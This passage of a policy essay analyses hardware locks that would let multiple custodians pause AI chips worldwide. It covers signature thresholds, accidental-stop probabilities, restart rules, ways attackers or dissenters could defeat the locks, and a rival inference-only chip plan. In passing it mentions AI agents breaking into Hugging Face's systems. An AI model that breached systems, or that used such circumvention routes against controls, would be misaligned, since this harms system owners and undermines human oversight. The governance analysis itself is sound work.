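| Five of seven, all separate | 0.02% | 74% | 0.2% |
| Five of seven, one operator with three shares | 0.5% | 99.7% | 41% |
| Buterin's three of three | 0.1% | Almost certain | 79% |

Buterin's rule would probably stop the world's industrial AI compute by accident within a year, even if each of the three bodies failed to sign in only one week in a hundred. If each failed in one week in a thousand, the chance would still be about 14%. The bodies could sign several weeks in advance to avoid this, but then a refusal would take several weeks to have an effect.

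Concentrated shares can also prevent a needed stop. Suppose the machines are dangerous and each custodian has an even chance of recognising this and refusing to sign. With seven separate custodians, there is a 77% chance that at least three refuse, which is enough to stop the machines. If an operator holds three of the shares and wants to continue, three of the other four custodians must refuse, and the chance falls to 31%. Under Buterin's rule, one refusal out of three is enough, so the chance of a stop is 87.5%.

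All these figures are based on the optimistic assumption that custodians decide independently. If seven custodians relied on the same report from the developer, a single mistake in it might lead them all to sign or all to refuse.

### How far the comparison with blockchains holds

People who refuse to join a blockchain override can usually carry on, as the users of Ethereum Classic did. AI custodians who refused to join a shutdown would need a copy of the model's weights and chips without a lock to carry on alone. But Buterin's pause would leave 1–10% of the world's compute running, and dissenters could try to pool some of it through decentralised training.

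Unlike some changes to a ledger, stopping an AI chip can't reverse harm already done. The stop itself is easier to undo, because the chips can restart and developers can resume training from the last saved version. When the evidence is unclear, this favours stopping first and investigating afterwards, as long as hospitals and other users who depend on the models have a fallback.

Chips that need weekly signatures would usually take longer to stop than the Cronos network, which its validators stopped in under two hours. If a custodian decided to refuse to sign at a random moment in the week, the chips would run for another three and a half days on average. Hourly signatures would cut this to half an hour, but would create 168 times as many chances for an accidental stop.

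It would make more sense to let the staff who run the machines, or any two custodians, order an immediate stop lasting one day. After that, the chips would stay off if the weekly signatures were withheld. Withholding them would also stop the chips if the staff ignored the order. Ending the one-day stop early should take more than a narrow majority of those who vote, which was enough on THORChain.

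Whoever decides on a stop should have some reason to care what it costs. Validators who halt a blockchain usually own some of its coins, so they lose money if users leave. An international body that withheld its signature from AI chips would lose nothing directly, and the losses would fall on the chips' owners. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of data centre costs $30 billion. If the equipment is useful for five years, a stop would waste about $16 million a day for each gigawatt. A two-year pause would use up $12 billion of its value, not counting customers' losses.

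Owners therefore have a motive to keep signing when they shouldn't, while outside bodies lose little by being too cautious. A mix of owners and outside bodies seems better than either alone. The parties could also pay into a compensation fund in advance, so that agreeing to a justified stop wouldn't ruin an owner.

Restarting the chips takes as many signatures as keeping them running. In the seven-custodian example, the three who stopped the machines can keep them off for as long as they like. Under Buterin's rule, a single body could do the same to chips worldwide. Buterin envisions a pause of one or two years, but the signature rule doesn't limit how long it lasts.

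Chips could need fewer signatures once a pause has lasted two years, much as Ethereum's inactivity leak gradually reduces the voting power of validators who stop voting. But an attacker with two of the three keys could wait for the requirement to drop, and the danger that justified the pause might still be there.

### Objections from chip makers and governments

In August 2025 Nvidia publicly opposed kill switches in its chips. One concern is that hackers could attack any mechanism that can stop a chip. Dividing the keys makes such an attack harder. In the seven-custodian example, an attacker would have to block three custodians at once to stop the machines.

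A flaw in the lock itself would be worse, because every chip of the same design would have it. Nobody can change the keys in Petrie's locks after manufacture, which stops an owner from replacing them but also stops honest custodians from replacing a stolen one. Manufacturers could instead build in only long-term keys that approve short-lived ones, as on Tor. That wouldn't help if someone broke the signature method. Petrie uses ECDSA, whose signatures a powerful quantum computer could forge, and the only remedy might be to replace the chips.

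Many governments would object to foreign control over their computers. Ansari considers this the main obstacle to switching off chips remotely, and notes that nobody has worked out in detail how several countries could share that authority. Recent attempts to slow AI down have shown this distrust. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow its progress. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused, and China's state-run Global Times described the idea as a way to preserve American dominance.

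Buterin would limit everyone equally. He rejects the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that the United States should first win a decisive lead in AI and then force China to accept limits. If American and Chinese bodies each held one of the three required signatures, neither country could restart the chips without the other, and neither could stop the other's chips without stopping its own. This is a good reason to prefer signatures that work on every chip, even though they can't be used to stop the chips at just one site.

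But equal treatment only works if both countries install the locks. Coinlive quotes a critic who called the plan naive because nobody would enforce it by military means. Buterin agreed that it would be difficult, but thought it less difficult than other kinds of pause, because the hardware would enforce it and countries would make the important decisions before the dangerous period began. He is right that a country with locked chips would find it hard to back out suddenly. The critic's objection still applies to the years before that, when each country would have to trust the others not to make unlocked chips in secret.

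Inspectors would have few factories to watch for now, since fewer than two dozen in the world could make chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres in 2023. Ansari warns that this may change before engineers finish the locks.

People also disagree about whether a year or two would be long enough to help. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, much longer than America's lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to cooperate. Amodei had written the day before that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. Buterin calls his proposed pause a stopgap, since a task that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years. His plan would therefore suit a short emergency better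 than the long slowdown Lifland wants.

A rival proposal requires no signatures. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers suggested that manufacturers stop making chips that can train AI models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but aren't practical for training new ones. In the Nautilus interview *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, describe a pause in training of perhaps ten years. The restriction would be part of the chip's design, so no custodian could be bribed to lift it.

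Inference-only chips would do less about models that already exist. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems were running on finished models, so such chips could have run them too. Holliday says the chips could accept only approved models, but then somebody would again have to be trusted to approve them. The chips might also help developers train models by trial and reward. Producing the attempts only requires running the model, so a developer could do that on inference-only chips and need far fewer of the older kind for the learning.

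Existing chips are a problem for both proposals because they have no such restrictions and nobody can add new circuits to them. Their share of the world's AI compute would shrink as companies installed new chips. If total compute doubled every year and every new chip had a lock, unlocked chips would make up about 6% of the total after four years, even if owners kept them all. A pause could then cut compute by about 94%, which is within Buterin's range. Slower construction, which he supported in November 2026, would delay this. If compute doubled only every two years, unlocked chips would still make up a quarter of the total after four years.

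Cloud companies can already close accounts, so a developer could sign a contract requiring its cloud company to cut it off in any week when fewer than five of seven custodians approve. This would need no new hardware and could allow a stop within minutes, but it would work only if the cloud company honored the contract.
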